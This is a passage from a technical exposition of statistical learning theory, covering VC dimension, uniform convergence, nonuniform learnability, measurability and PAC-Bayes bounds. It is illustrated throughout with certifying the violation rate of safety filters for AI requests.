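The condition n ≥ 2/ε² hardly matters in practice, since the right-hand side is above 1 for smaller samples. If the VC dimension is finite, Π(2n) grows no faster than a power of n, while the exponential factor shrinks much faster, so the probability goes to zero as the sample grows. The growth function replaces the M used for finite classes, and the union bound is taken over labellings of points instead of over hypotheses.

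### What the classical bound gives for filters

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives a margin of

√( 8( ln Π(2n) + ln(4/δ) ) / n ).

With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, Π(2n) for thresholds is 20,001 and the margin is about 0.107. The next table compares this margin with those of the other classes at the same n and δ.

| Filters | Labellings of n points, at most | VC dimension | Margin |
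|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on one score | n + 1 | 1 | 0.107 |
| Interval on one score | n(n + 1)/2 + 1 | 2 | 0.137 |
| Half-plane on two scores | n² − n + 2 | 3 | 0.139 |
| Any finite list of scores | 2ⁿ | infinite | 3.3 (vacuous) |

For larger classes we usually know the VC dimension d but not the growth function, so we have to use (2en/d)^d instead. The margin is then 0.71 at d = 100 and exceeds 1 from d = 228 onwards.

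These margins are wide compared with the 0.020 that the union bound gave for the 101 thresholds, or the 0.025 that the finite-class formula would give with 20,001 in place of 101. The difference comes mostly from the constants. Symmetrisation allows only half of ε for the difference between the two samples, which doubles the margin. The margin doubles again because the proof compares two noisy rates, whereas Hoeffding's inequality for a single filter compares one noisy rate with a fixed number.

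For filters with no observed violations, the argument is simpler and the result is better. Suppose that a filter has no violations on the real sample and at least nε/2 on the ghost sample. After the random swaps this can only be the case if every one of those violations lands in the ghost sample, which has a probability of at most 2^(−nε/2). Schapire derives from this a violation rate of at most

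(2/n)( log₂ Π(2n) + log₂(1/δ) + 1 ),

which is 0.0039 for thresholds.

The VC bound can also be tighter than the finite-class bound when the class is finite. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues consider rules that add up weighted answers to k yes/no questions and compare the total with a threshold. A filter could check whether each of k suspicious words appears in a request. There are at least 2^(k(k−1)/2) such rules, so ln M grows with the square of k, but the VC dimension is at most k + 1. The VC bound's advantage therefore grows with k. For k = 100 and 10,000 requests without a violation, the finite-class bound is at least 0.34, while the VC bound is 0.18.

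Later work has reduced the constants. In *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion*, Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2021) keep the ghost sample but calculate the probabilities in the swapping step exactly. They also let the ghost sample differ in size from the real one. For a threshold filter that lets through 50 of 10,000 unsafe requests, the classical upper bound on the violation rate is 11.2%. Their bound is about 1.1%, even when the two samples are the same size.

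A bound with a better asymptotic rate can still be looser at practical sample sizes. Chaining removes the factor ln(n/d) from the bound, so the margin shrinks like √(d/n), the best possible rate. Leboeuf and colleagues calculate that one such bound becomes tighter than the classical one only when the sample has around 10^335 examples for each unit of VC dimension.

### A sharper bound for thresholds

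The union bound adds up the failure probabilities of all 20,001 labellings in full, even though neighbouring thresholds mostly fail on the same samples.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality uses this overlap. It bounds the largest error, over all real thresholds at once, in estimating the share of inputs that score above a threshold. The 1956 proof left the constant unspecified. Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, showed that the probability of an error above t at one or more thresholds is at most 2exp(−2nt²), and that the leading constant 2 cannot be improved. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses the inequality to draw a confidence band around an entire estimated distribution, with a half-width of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

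For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the half-width is about 0.014. Hoeffding's inequality gives exactly the same two-sided margin for a single threshold chosen in advance. The developer only needs an upper limit on the violation rate, so a one-sided bound is enough. For errors in one direction, Massart's constant is 1, provided the resulting failure probability is at most one half. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (2024) removes that restriction. The one-sided margin is then 0.012, again the same as Hoeffding's for one fixed filter.

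A developer who fixes the classifier and tunes only the threshold can therefore choose any real number, by any method, after looking at the data. If the chosen filter let through 50 of the 10,000 requests, its true violation rate is at most 1.7% with 95% confidence, the same bound the developer could have claimed by fixing the threshold before the test. The union bound for 101 thresholds gives 2.5%. So an uncountable class can have a smaller margin than a finite subset of it, if the proof for the larger class makes better use of its structure.

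Blumer and colleagues give a similar direct argument for rectangles. Their example is learning what counts as a "medium build" from people's heights and weights, when the true rule is a range of each. The learner returns the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples. This rectangle lies inside the true one, so any error must fall in strips along the true rectangle's four sides. If the sample contains a point in each of four such strips of probability ε/4, the total error is below ε. A union bound over the four strips shows that (4/ε)ln(4/δ) examples are enough, or about 1,750 for an error of 1% with 95% confidence. Rectangles have VC dimension 4, for which the general theorem in the same paper gives a bound of about 33,000 examples.

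Neither shortcut works if the class changes much. Once training also adjusts the classifier that produces the scores, the filters no longer lie in a single order from strict to lenient, and the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality does not cover them, though VC dimension still applies.

### The fundamental theorem

The fundamental theorem of statistical learning shows that VC dimension, so far used only as a tool in a proof, also determines which classes can be learned at all.

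The theorem concerns a learner that receives requests correctly labeled "safe" or "unsafe" and tries to find a filter that agrees with the labels on future requests. An unknown target hypothesis in the class produces the labels. The class is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if, for every ε and δ, there is a sample size from which some learning algorithm returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis with error at most ε. The sample size may depend on ε and δ, but not on the target or on the distribution of requests.

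Blumer and colleagues proved in 1989 that a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, under a mild measurability condition. (The condition is needed for their claim that every algorithm that fits the sample succeeds, as de Arruda Campos, Fernandes and de Oliveira Rodrigues (2026), in *A Borel Concept Class of VC Dimension One*, confirm with a counterexample.) For dimension d, it is enough to have

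max( (4/ε) log₂(2/δ), (8d/ε) log₂(13/ε) )

examples and return any hypothesis in the class that fits them all. The proof uses the ghost sample again.

The same condition determines whether a class is learnable when the labels contain errors or no hypothesis in the class fits them perfectly. Learning theorists call this the agnostic case, and the aim is to do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the class. Uniform convergence is enough to achieve this, because if every empirical risk is within ε/2 of the true risk, the hypothesis with the lowest empirical risk has a true risk at most ε above the best in the class. *VC Theory Overview* (Skalse, 2023), an introduction for AI alignment researchers, gives the number of examples required as proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε². The accuracy ε is now squared because the learner has to estimate error rates and can no longer discard every hypothesis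 that makes a mistake.

### Why infinite VC dimension prevents learning

The other half of the theorem rests on a no-free-lunch argument. Suppose a class has infinite VC dimension and someone proposes an algorithm that needs n examples. The class shatters some set of 2n requests, so it contains all 2^(2n) labellings of them. Let the distribution be uniform over these requests, and let the target be any of the labellings.

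The learner sees at most n different requests, so at least n remain unseen. For any unseen request, half of the labellings that agree with the examples mark it as safe and half as unsafe, so the returned filter is wrong about that request for half of these labellings. Averaged over all possible targets, the filter is therefore wrong on half of the unseen requests. These make up at least half of the distribution, so the filter's average error is at least 1/4.

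At least one target must have an expected error at least as large as the average over the targets. For that target, the error averages at least 1/4 over the draw of the sample and cannot exceed 1, so it is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. Because the class shatters 2n points for every n, for any algorithm and any sample size n there is a target and a distribution for which the algorithm fails in this way.

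When the dimension d is finite, a refinement of the argument gives a lower limit on the number of examples. It puts most of the probability on a single point of the shattered set and spreads the rest over the other points, instead of using a uniform distribution, so the learner rarely sees the points that matter. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues used this construction in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* to show that the number must grow at least in proportion to d/ε. The textbook chapter gives a version with explicit constants, in which any algorithm with fewer than (d − 1)/(32ε) examples has an error above ε with a probability of at least 1% for some target and distribution.

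The upper and lower limits grow at the same rate apart from a logarithmic factor, but in practice they are far apart. For d = 101, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the lower limit is about 310 examples and the upper limit is about 836,000.

Skalse emphasises that these are worst-case results. The lower limit means that some labelling and some distribution are hard to learn, though a developer may never meet either. The upper limit holds for every distribution, provided that future requests come from the same distribution as the sample. Covering the worst case makes a safety guarantee valuable when nobody knows what requests users will send, but the theorem gives no protection if users change their behaviour after the filter goes into service.

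### Real-valued losses

Some safety specifications score an output's harm from 0 to 1 instead of classifying it as a violation or not. Counting labellings then fails, because an uncountable class can assign infinitely many different losses to a single output. Two other measures of a class's size can replace the growth function.

Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can match random noise. Each of the n examples gets an independent random sign σᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For each hypothesis, we multiply the loss on each example by that example's sign and take the average. The Rademacher complexity 𝓡 is the expected value of the highest such average in the class, taken over the signs and the sample. A class with one hypothesis has a complexity of zero, since the signs cancel on average. A class that can produce every pattern of zero and one losses on the sample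 has a complexity of 1/2, because some hypothesis has loss one exactly where the signs are positive, and on average half of them are.

As *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* proves, with probability at least 1 − δ every hypothesis in the class satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2𝓡 + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The proof starts from the fact that changing one example moves the largest gap between true and empirical risk by at most 1/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, this gap is therefore close to its average with high probability. The ghost sample and random swaps then show that the average is at most 2𝓡. For a class with a complexity of 1/2, the bound is vacuous because the gap can never exceed 1.

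For threshold filters, if we sort the sample by score and add up the random signs one by one, the running total is a random walk. A filter's violations are the requests below its threshold, so its sum is the walk's position after that many steps, and the maximum over all thresholds is the walk's highest point. For 10,000 steps, the highest point averages about 80, so 𝓡 is about 0.008 and the margin is 0.016 + 0.012 = 0.028, roughly a quarter of the classical 0.107. The margin is smaller because neighbouring thresholds correspond to neighbouring positions of the same walk, and the calculation does not count them as separate chances to fail. Bounding 𝓡 through the growth function instead loses much of this gain and gives a margin of 0.055.

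Another advantage of Rademacher complexity is that the developer can estimate it from the sample, although this makes the final term of the bound more than three times as large (0.041 instead of 0.012 for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05). The estimate reflects the actual distribution of requests, whereas VC dimension always allows for the worst one. The estimate can be hard to compute, however, because the developer must find the hypothesis that best fits each set of random signs, and for some classes no efficient way to do this is known.

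Covering numbers lead back to finite classes more directly. Choose a small distance r, and look for a finite set of hypotheses such that every hypothesis in the class has nearly the same losses as one of them, differing by at most r on every input. The covering number N(r) is the size of the smallest such set. The developer applies the finite-class bound to the N(r) chosen hypotheses. Moving from any other hypothesis to its nearest neighbour in the set changes both the true and the empirical risk by at most r, so with probability at least 1 − δ every hypothesis in the class satisfies

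R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + 2r + √( (ln N(r) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Suppose a model has ten parameters between 0 and 1, and its loss on any input changes by at most ten times the largest change in a parameter. For r = 0.002, a grid of 2,500 values for each parameter is fine enough, so N(r) is at most 2,500^10. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the total margin is 0.068. A smaller r reduces the first term but requires a larger grid, and the developer can choose the r that gives the smallest total margin before seeing the data.

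This simple version requires losses that change gradually. A threshold filter's violation loss jumps from 0 to 1, so any two different thresholds disagree completely on requests that score between them, and no finite set of thresholds is close to all the others on every input. For such losses, mathematicians instead measure distance by average disagreement, and the resulting covering numbers are also finite for a class of finite VC dimension.

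VC dimension has a counterpart for real-valued functions. In *Scale-sensitive dimensions, uniform convergence, and learnability*, Alon, Ben-David and colleagues use a dimension that depends on a chosen scale. A set of points counts as shattered only if each point has a reference level such that, for every combination of above and below, some function in the class is on the specified side of each level by at least that scale. Variations smaller than this scale therefore do not add to the dimension. For functions with values between 0 and 1, uniform convergence holds for every distribution exactly when this dimension is finite at every scale.

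## Why countable does not mean learnable, and uncountable does not mean unlearnable

A developer needs a countable class to apply the union bound to individual hypotheses, and a class of finite VC dimension to set in advance a sample size that is enough to learn it. Neither condition implies the other. The finite subsets of the natural numbers form a countable class with infinite VC dimension, while real-valued thresholds form an uncountable class with VC dimension 1.

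In this section, the developer receives requests labelled "safe" or "unsafe", as in the fundamental theorem. A filter's loss is 1 when its decision disagrees with the label and 0 otherwise, so R(h) is its error rate.

### A countable class that no fixed sample size can serve

Every request is a finite string of characters, so we can number all possible requests 1, 2, 3 and so on. Suppose each filter blocks a finite list of requests and passes all others. We can number the filters too, by writing 1 for each blocked request and 0 for each passed one, starting from the right, and reading the result as a binary number. The filter that blocks requests 1 and 3 becomes 101, or five. Each filter gets a different whole number, so the class of filters is countable.

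Like the filters that block a finite list of scores, these filters shatter sets of every size, so the class has infinite VC dimension. By the no-free-lunch argument, no algorithm has a single sample size that suffices for every filter in the class and every distribution.

The class of real-valued thresholds is uncountable but learnable. Suppose a request is unsafe exactly when its score is at or above some real number, and the developer sets the filter's threshold to the lowest score among the unsafe examples. The filter then errs only on unsafe requests that score below all of those examples. Its error rate can exceed 1% only if no example falls in a strip of scores just above the true threshold that has a probability of at least 1%. With 300 examples, the chance of this is at most 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So 300 examples are enough for an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, wherever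 the true threshold lies.

The weighted union bound still applies to the finite lists. The code for histogram filters, with requests in place of bins, describes a filter in 2m bits if the last request it blocks is number m. If the developer chooses the filter with the shortest codeword among those that fit every example, that codeword is no longer than the true filter's. The bound for hypotheses with no observed errors then gives an error rate of at most (2m ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, where m is the number of the last request that the true filter blocks. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence takes about 7,200 examples if m is 50, 70,000 if m is 500, and 690,000 if m is 5,000.

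Because the developer does not know m, they cannot tell before training how many examples will be enough. But after training, they can compute a valid bound from the codeword of the returned filter.

### Nonuniform learnability

A class is nonuniformly learnable if there is an algorithm and a function s(ε, δ, h) with the following property. For every hypothesis h in the class and every distribution, if the algorithm receives at least s(ε, δ, h) examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ it returns a hypothesis with risk at most R(h) + ε. PAC learnability is the special case in which s does not depend on h. The function s may not depend on the distribution in either case.

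A class of binary classifiers is nonuniformly learnable exactly when it is a countable union of classes of finite VC dimension. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) credits this theorem to Gyora Benedek and Alon Itai, who proved it in 1994. Each class in the union may itself be uncountable.

To see why a nonuniformly learnable class must be such a union, take an algorithm that learns it and let Hₙ be the set of hypotheses for which n examples are enough to reach ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1. Each hypothesis needs only finitely many examples, so it belongs to some Hₙ. If Hₙ shattered a set of 2n points, then by the no-free-lunch argument there would be a target in Hₙ and a distribution for which the algorithm's error, after n examples, exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. But by the definition of Hₙ, the error exceeds 0.1 with probability at most 0.1, so the VC dimension of Hₙ must be less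 than 2n.

To prove the converse, we need an algorithm that learns any countable union of classes of finite VC dimension. A single hypothesis forms a class of VC dimension 0, so every countable class is such a union. For countable classes, we already have an algorithm from the weighted union bound. For the general case, we combine that bound with symmetrisation.

### Structural risk minimisation

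Suppose the class is the union of H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on, each with finite VC dimension. Before seeing the data, the developer gives each Hₖ a weight w(k), with the weights summing to at most 1, and allows the VC bound for Hₖ to fail with probability at most w(k)δ. By the union bound over the list of classes, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis h in every Hₖ satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( 8( ln Πₖ(2n) + ln(4/(w(k)δ)) ) / n ),

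where Πₖ is the growth function of Hₖ. Structural risk minimisation, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1974, returns the hypothesis for which the right-hand side is smallest. For any fixed h, the margin shrinks to zero as n grows, so the returned hypothesis eventually has a risk at most ε above R(h). This proves the other half of the theorem.

Polynomial classifiers are the standard example of an uncountable class that is nonuniformly learnable. The filter computes a polynomial p of the request's score x and blocks the request if p(x) ≥ 0. A polynomial of degree k changes sign at most k times, so the filter divides the scores into at most k + 1 bands, which it alternately blocks and passes. Polynomials of degree at most k give a class of VC dimension k + 1. The class of all polynomial classifiers has infinite VC dimension, but it is nonuniformly learnable because it is a countable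 union of these classes, one for each degree.

The next table uses n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and weights w(k) = 1/(k(k + 1)). The observed error rates are invented for illustration.

| Highest degree allowed | Margin if fixed in advance | Margin with weights | Observed error rate | Bound with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.12 | 0.232 |
| 3 | 0.162 | 0.168 | 0.03 | 0.198 |
| 10 | 0.267 | 0.274 | 0.01 | 0.284 |

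Structural risk minimisation would select the degree-3 filter. A developer who looked only at the observed errors would choose degree 10 or higher, since a polynomial of high enough degree can fit any labelling of distinct scores.

Leaving the degree open adds less than 0.01 to each margin. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives a general version of this comparison. If Hₖ has VC dimension k, not knowing k in advance increases the number of examples needed to compete with a hypothesis in Hₖ by an amount that grows only with the logarithm of k.

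Sterkenburg uses this asymmetry to defend the method even for a developer who has no reason to think that the truth is simple. For a nested sequence of 100 classes with VC dimensions 1 to 100, the error term for the 25th class is about half of the term for the whole collection as a single class. If only the 100th class contains a good hypothesis, the term is slightly larger than it would be without the division. If the method returns a hypothesis from far down the list, the developer learns that the ordering was poor and can start again. However, as with the choice of weights, the theory does not identify a best division.

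Some penalty of this kind is unavoidable. Sterkenburg proves that minimising the observed error alone cannot nonuniformly learn any class of infinite VC dimension. The proof takes any hypothesis h in the class and a set of 2n points that the class shatters. The distribution is uniform over these points, and each label agrees with h with probability two thirds. On average, about 61% of the draws in a sample of n examples are points that appear only once. Since the class can produce any labelling of the points, the learner copies the noise at each of these. For large n, its risk exceeds that of h by at least 1/48, with probability above 1/45.

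The value of nonuniform learnability depends on what the developer needs. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David) calls PAC learnability the only useful definition for someone who wants to know how many examples to collect. It also notes that PAC and nonuniform learnability both provide an upper bound on the risk of the returned hypothesis. A certificate needs only that bound, so a class of infinite VC dimension can still yield certificates, although nobody can promise in advance that they will be good enough.

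### All subsets of the natural numbers

If filters can also block any infinite set of requests, the class contains every subset of the natural numbers and is uncountable by Cantor's diagonal argument. It isn't even a countable union of classes of finite VC dimension, and an exercise in *Understanding Machine Learning* outlines a proof.

Suppose the class were the union of H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on, where each Hₖ has finite VC dimension dₖ. We split the natural numbers into separate blocks, with dₖ + 1 numbers in the k-th block. Hₖ cannot shatter a set of that size, so at least one labelling of the k-th block comes from no filter in Hₖ. We choose one such labelling for each block and join them into a single filter. This filter disagrees with every member of Hₖ somewhere in the k-th block, so it belongs to none of the Hₖ, although it is a subset of the natural numbers. The proof uses Cantor's construction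 with blocks in place of digits, and it works for any class that shatters an infinite set.

Some algorithms learn all subsets of the natural numbers in a weaker sense, called consistency, in which the number of examples needed may also depend on the distribution. One such algorithm memorises the examples, repeats the majority label for any request it has seen and gives a default answer for the rest. For each distribution, its error approaches that of the best possible filter as it sees more examples, because unseen requests become rare. But consistency does not bound the error at any particular sample size, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David doubt that memorising should count as learning.

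For some classes, restricting a parameter to fractions changes whether the class is nonuniformly learnable. Suppose a filter blocks a number x when sin(αx) > 0, and training chooses the single parameter α. Sterkenburg mentions sine functions as a one-parameter class of infinite VC dimension. Let the inputs be 10π, 100π, 1,000π and so on, and let α be a decimal that uses only the digits 1 and 2. The filter then blocks the i-th input exactly when the i-th digit of α after the decimal point is 2. Real values of α can therefore produce every labelling of this infinite set, so the class is not nonuniformly learnable. If α must be a fraction, the class is countable and therefore nonuniformly learnable, although its VC dimension is still infinite because it shatters every finite set of these inputs.

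| Class | Size | VC dimension | PAC learnable | Nonuniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds that are fractions | countable | 1 | yes | yes |
| Real thresholds | uncountable | 1 | yes | yes |
| Finite subsets of the natural numbers | countable | infinite | no | yes |
| Sine filters, α a fraction | countable | infinite | no | yes |
| Polynomial classifiers of every degree | uncountable | infinite | no | yes |
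| Sine filters, α real | uncountable | infinite | no | no |
| All subsets of the natural numbers | uncountable | infinite | no | no |

These results require the learner to succeed under every distribution. Some classes become much easier to learn if we allow only continuous distributions, which give each value probability zero. Pestov (2011), in *PAC learnability under non-atomic measures*, considers the class of filters that either block all but finitely many scores or pass all but finitely many. This class is uncountable and has infinite VC dimension. Under a continuous distribution, one labelled example is enough to learn it, because with probability one the label reveals whether to block everything or pass everything. A learner that fits each sample with a finite list of blocked scores still fails when the true filter blocks all but finitely many scores.

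### Events without a probability

Countable classes have another advantage. Probability theory cannot assign a probability to every set of outcomes, and mathematicians call the sets that have one measurable. A countable union of measurable sets is always measurable, so for a countable class, the event that at least one filter has a misleading observed error rate has a probability. An uncountable union of measurable sets may not be measurable, so for an uncountable class, this event may not have a probability for the VC bound to limit.

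Textbook proofs often pass over this problem. Krapp and Wirth (2024) make the hidden assumptions in the proofs for the agnostic case explicit in *Measurability in the Fundamental Theorem of Statistical Learning*. Many uncountable classes satisfy such assumptions because every hypothesis in the class is a limit of hypotheses from a single countable subset. For example, a filter with any real threshold above 0 is the limit of filters whose thresholds are fractions approaching it from below. Each score eventually gets the same decision from these filters as from the limit, so a sample that is misleading for the real threshold is also misleading for some fractional threshold, up to an arbitrarily small difference.

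In 1980, Mark Durst and Richard Dudley published a class for which the theorem fails. Their example assumes the continuum hypothesis, which is that no infinite set is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. We can then order the numbers between 0 and 1 so that every non-empty set of them has a first member and only countably many numbers come before any given one. For each number y, let the filter h_y block the scores that come before y in this order.

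These filters are thresholds in the new order, so their VC dimension is 1. Suppose that all requests are unsafe and their scores are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. Each filter blocks only countably many scores, which have a total probability of zero, so its true error rate is 100%. But however many examples the developer collects, some number y comes after all their scores in the new order, so h_y blocks every example and has an observed error rate of 0% despite its true error rate of 100%.

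In *PAC learnability versus VC dimension*, Pestov (2011) traces the failure to Fubini's theorem, which lets us calculate a probability involving two independent draws by fixing either one first. Suppose we draw two scores, x and y, and want the probability that x comes before y in the new order. If we fix y, only countably many values of x come before it, so the answer is 0. If we fix x, all but countably many values of y come after it, so the answer is 1. By symmetry, the answer should be one half. The event has no probability, and symmetrisation fails because it requires swapping real and ghost requests in events like this one.

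Blumer and colleagues extended the example to show that learning can also fail. They added one filter that blocks everything, which leaves the VC dimension at 1. A rule that returns the first h_y, in the new order, that blocks all the unsafe examples fits every sample. But if every request is unsafe, the rule always returns a filter that blocks only countably many scores, and its error rate is 100% at every sample size.

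Pestov shows that a different rule does learn this class. It puts the filter that blocks everything first on the list and always returns the first filter that fits the sample. More generally, assuming Martin's axiom, he proves that some rule PAC learns every class of finite VC dimension, provided only that each hypothesis is measurable and the inputs form a standard kind of space. Martin's axiom follows from the continuum hypothesis but can also hold when the latter is false. It implies that, under a continuous distribution, a union of probability-zero sets still has probability zero if there are fewer sets than real numbers.

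Pestov's rule lists the whole class, in an order that may continue after infinitely many places, and returns the first hypothesis that fits. It never goes past the true hypothesis, so for any given target it chooses from fewer hypotheses than there are real numbers. Under Martin's axiom, such a collection behaves like a countable one, and the usual bound applies. The proof shows that such a list exists but doesn't give a way to construct it.

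Pestov left open whether the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC, are enough to prove that a rule fitting every sample can fail to learn a class of finite VC dimension. In August 2026, de Arruda Campos and colleagues proved this in ZFC by constructing such a rule and a class of VC dimension 1. Every hypothesis in the class is a Borel set, meaning a set built from intervals by countably many steps of combining and taking complements, so a class can be badly behaved even when each of its hypotheses is well behaved.

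Gupta (2026), in *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, gives a condition that rules out such cases for most classes of interest in the realisable setting, where some hypothesis in the class produces the labels. The condition is that a filter's decision is a Borel function of its parameters and the input together. The combinations of parameters, real sample and ghost sample for which the filter's error rates on the two samples differ by at least ε/2 then form a Borel set. Discarding the parameters leaves the pairs of samples for which some filter has such a gap. These pairs may not form a Borel set, but they form an analytic set, and every analytic set has a well-defined probability under any distribution.

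Gupta used the proof assistant Lean 4 to check the main results in April 2026. These results also cover combinations in which one classifier decides which of two filters handles each request. The condition is strictly weaker than Krapp and Wirth's requirement that the largest gap be a Borel function of the two samples. A neural network with real-valued weights computes its output from sums, products and standard activation functions, then applies a threshold. Its decisions are therefore a Borel function of its weights and input, so the condition holds.

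### Learning problems that set theory cannot settle

For some learning problems, the standard axioms of set theory do not determine whether any learner exists. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017), in *On a learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC*, found the first such problem, which they later called "estimating the maximum". Taylor (2019), in *Learnability Can Be Independent of ZFC Axioms*, illustrates it with a website that must use a sample of its visitors to choose the advertisement that will appeal to the most visitors. In the case the axioms do not settle, the sample consists of numbers between 0 and 1 from an unknown distribution over countably many values. The learner must return a finite set of numbers that is nearly as probable as any finite set can be.

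If the examples were natural numbers, the learner could return every number up to the largest one in the sample. Among n + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that the last is larger than all the others is at most 1/(n + 1). With 99 examples, the returned set therefore misses at most 1% of the distribution on average.

Under the continuum hypothesis, two numbers from a finite sample can determine a finite set that contains the whole sample, as the largest number does when the sample consists of natural numbers. We arrange the numbers between 0 and 1 in the same order as in the Durst–Dudley example, and for each y fix a list of the countably many numbers before it. Given a finite sample, let y be its latest member in the order and x the other member that is furthest along y's list. The finite set consisting of y and its list as far as x then contains the whole sample.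 The learner returns the union of the sets that all pairs in its sample determine. After n draws, this union can miss the next draw only if that draw belongs to the pair for the enlarged sample, which has probability at most 2/(n + 1).

This method extends to larger sets. The size of the natural numbers is ℵ₀, the next infinite size is ℵ₁, and so on, and ℵ_ω is the first size above all of these. Ben-David and colleagues prove that k numbers are enough exactly when the domain is smaller than ℵₖ, and that the class of finite sets is learnable exactly when the domain is smaller than ℵ_ω. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen's work implies that ZFC can neither prove nor disprove that the class is learnable when the domain is the numbers between 0 and 1. So no quantity like VC dimension, whose lower bounds we can verify from finitely many points and hypotheses, can characterise learnability for this problem.

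Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that the case may not arise in practice. Taylor adds that the learner repeatedly uses the axiom of choice, which guarantees that the required orders exist without constructing them, so the learner is a mathematical function that no one could run as an algorithm.

A second result concerns learners that see only positive examples, such as a developer who has a collection of unsafe requests but no safe ones. In *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) require the learner to return a member of the class without using randomness, and they measure its error on safe and unsafe requests together. Their class has VC dimension 2 and is built from an infinite set A of requests and a separate list of "markers". Each filter in the class blocks either a single request or all of A plus one marker.

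If the sample contains two different requests from A, the true filter blocks all of A and one marker, but the sample may not show which marker. A learner that guesses the wrong one may block a very common safe request. A randomised learner avoids this by choosing from a long list of markers, so that it rarely picks any particular one. A deterministic learner's choice depends only on the sample. If A is large enough, an infinite version of Ramsey's theorem shows that, for any deterministic learner and sample size, A has an infinite subset on which every sample of different requests leads to the same marker. Some distribution on finitely many requests then makes the learner fail. When A has size ℵ_ω, whether a deterministic learner exists depends on axioms beyond ZFC.

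The paper proves within ZFC that, on any domain smaller than ℵ_ω, which includes every countable domain, such a learner exists exactly when the class satisfies three conditions. First, the class must have finite VC dimension. Second, for every large enough n, the learner must be able to list n filters that fit the sample so that each request appears in at most a small share of them, unless the sample already forces that request to be unsafe. Third, the set of requests that a single unsafe example forces to be unsafe must be a filter in the class.

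### The size of the domain and the size of the class

Both of these results depend on the size of the domain, the set of possible inputs, rather than the size of the class. Either can be larger than the other. All subsets of the natural numbers form an uncountable class on a countable domain, while the two filters "block everything" and "block nothing" form a finite class on any domain, including the real numbers.

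A countable domain removes the measurability problem for every class, even an uncountable one. There are only countably many possible samples of n requests, so every event is a countable union of single samples and has a probability. A countable domain also removes the dependence on extra axioms in both of the problems above. But some classes on a countable domain are still not learnable, such as the class of all finite subsets of the natural numbers, which is countable, and the class of all subsets, which is uncountable.

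Each input to a language model is a finite string, so the set of possible inputs is countable, and it is finite if input length is limited. Only finitely many models fit in a file of a given size. Models stored on computers therefore cannot form the Durst–Dudley class or the marker class on a set of size ℵ_ω.

Every finite class has finite VC dimension and is PAC learnable, but the number of examples needed can still be impractically large. For example, the class of all filters that block some subset of the first 20,000 requests has VC dimension 20,000. By the lower limit in the previous section, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate of 1% with 99% confidence for every target in this class and every distribution from fewer than about 62,000 examples. For a stored model, the size of the class relative to the sample is therefore what matters.

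A learner that runs on a computer must also be a computable function, whereas the fundamental theorem allows any mathematical function as a learning rule. *Recursively Enumerably Representable Classes and Computable Versions of the Fundamental Theorem* (Kattermann and Krapp, 2026) covers learning under this restriction. Finite VC dimension then no longer characterises the learnable classes, and researchers have introduced an "effective" VC dimension to recover a version of the theorem.

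## Spreading prior weight over an uncountable class (PAC-Bayes bounds)

PAC-Bayes bounds let a developer favour some hypotheses over others within an uncountable class, but the learner has to return a distribution over hypotheses instead of a single one. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) describes them as a generalisation of the union bound to sets of any size. The weighted union bound also lets a developer favour some hypotheses, but at most countably many can have positive weight. VC dimension works for many uncountable classes but treats every hypothesis in a class alike.

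### Paying for a distribution

A prior density gives weight to sets of hypotheses. If the prior P is uniform over thresholds between 0 and 1, each threshold has weight zero, but the interval from 0.495 to 0.505 has weight 0.01. To use this weight, the learner returns a distribution Q, called the posterior, and draws a filter from Q each time a request arrives. The developer must fix P before seeing the sample, but Q may depend on the sample in any way and, despite its name, need not come from P by Bayes' rule.

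The price of Q is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from P,

KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[ ln( q(h)/p(h) ) ],

where q and p are the densities of Q and P (or the weights, if the class is countable) and E_Q is the average over hypotheses drawn from Q. The divergence is zero if Q equals P and positive otherwise. If Q gives positive probability to a set that has probability zero under P, the divergence is infinite. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

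Suppose Q is uniform over thresholds from 0.495 to 0.505. On that interval q is 100 and p is 1, so the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The weighted union bound has the same ln 100 term for one of 100 equally weighted hypotheses.

David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds in the late 1990s, and Andreas Maurer tightened them in 2004. In a standard version, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every distribution Q satisfies

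E_Q R(h) ≤ E_Q R̂(h) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ).

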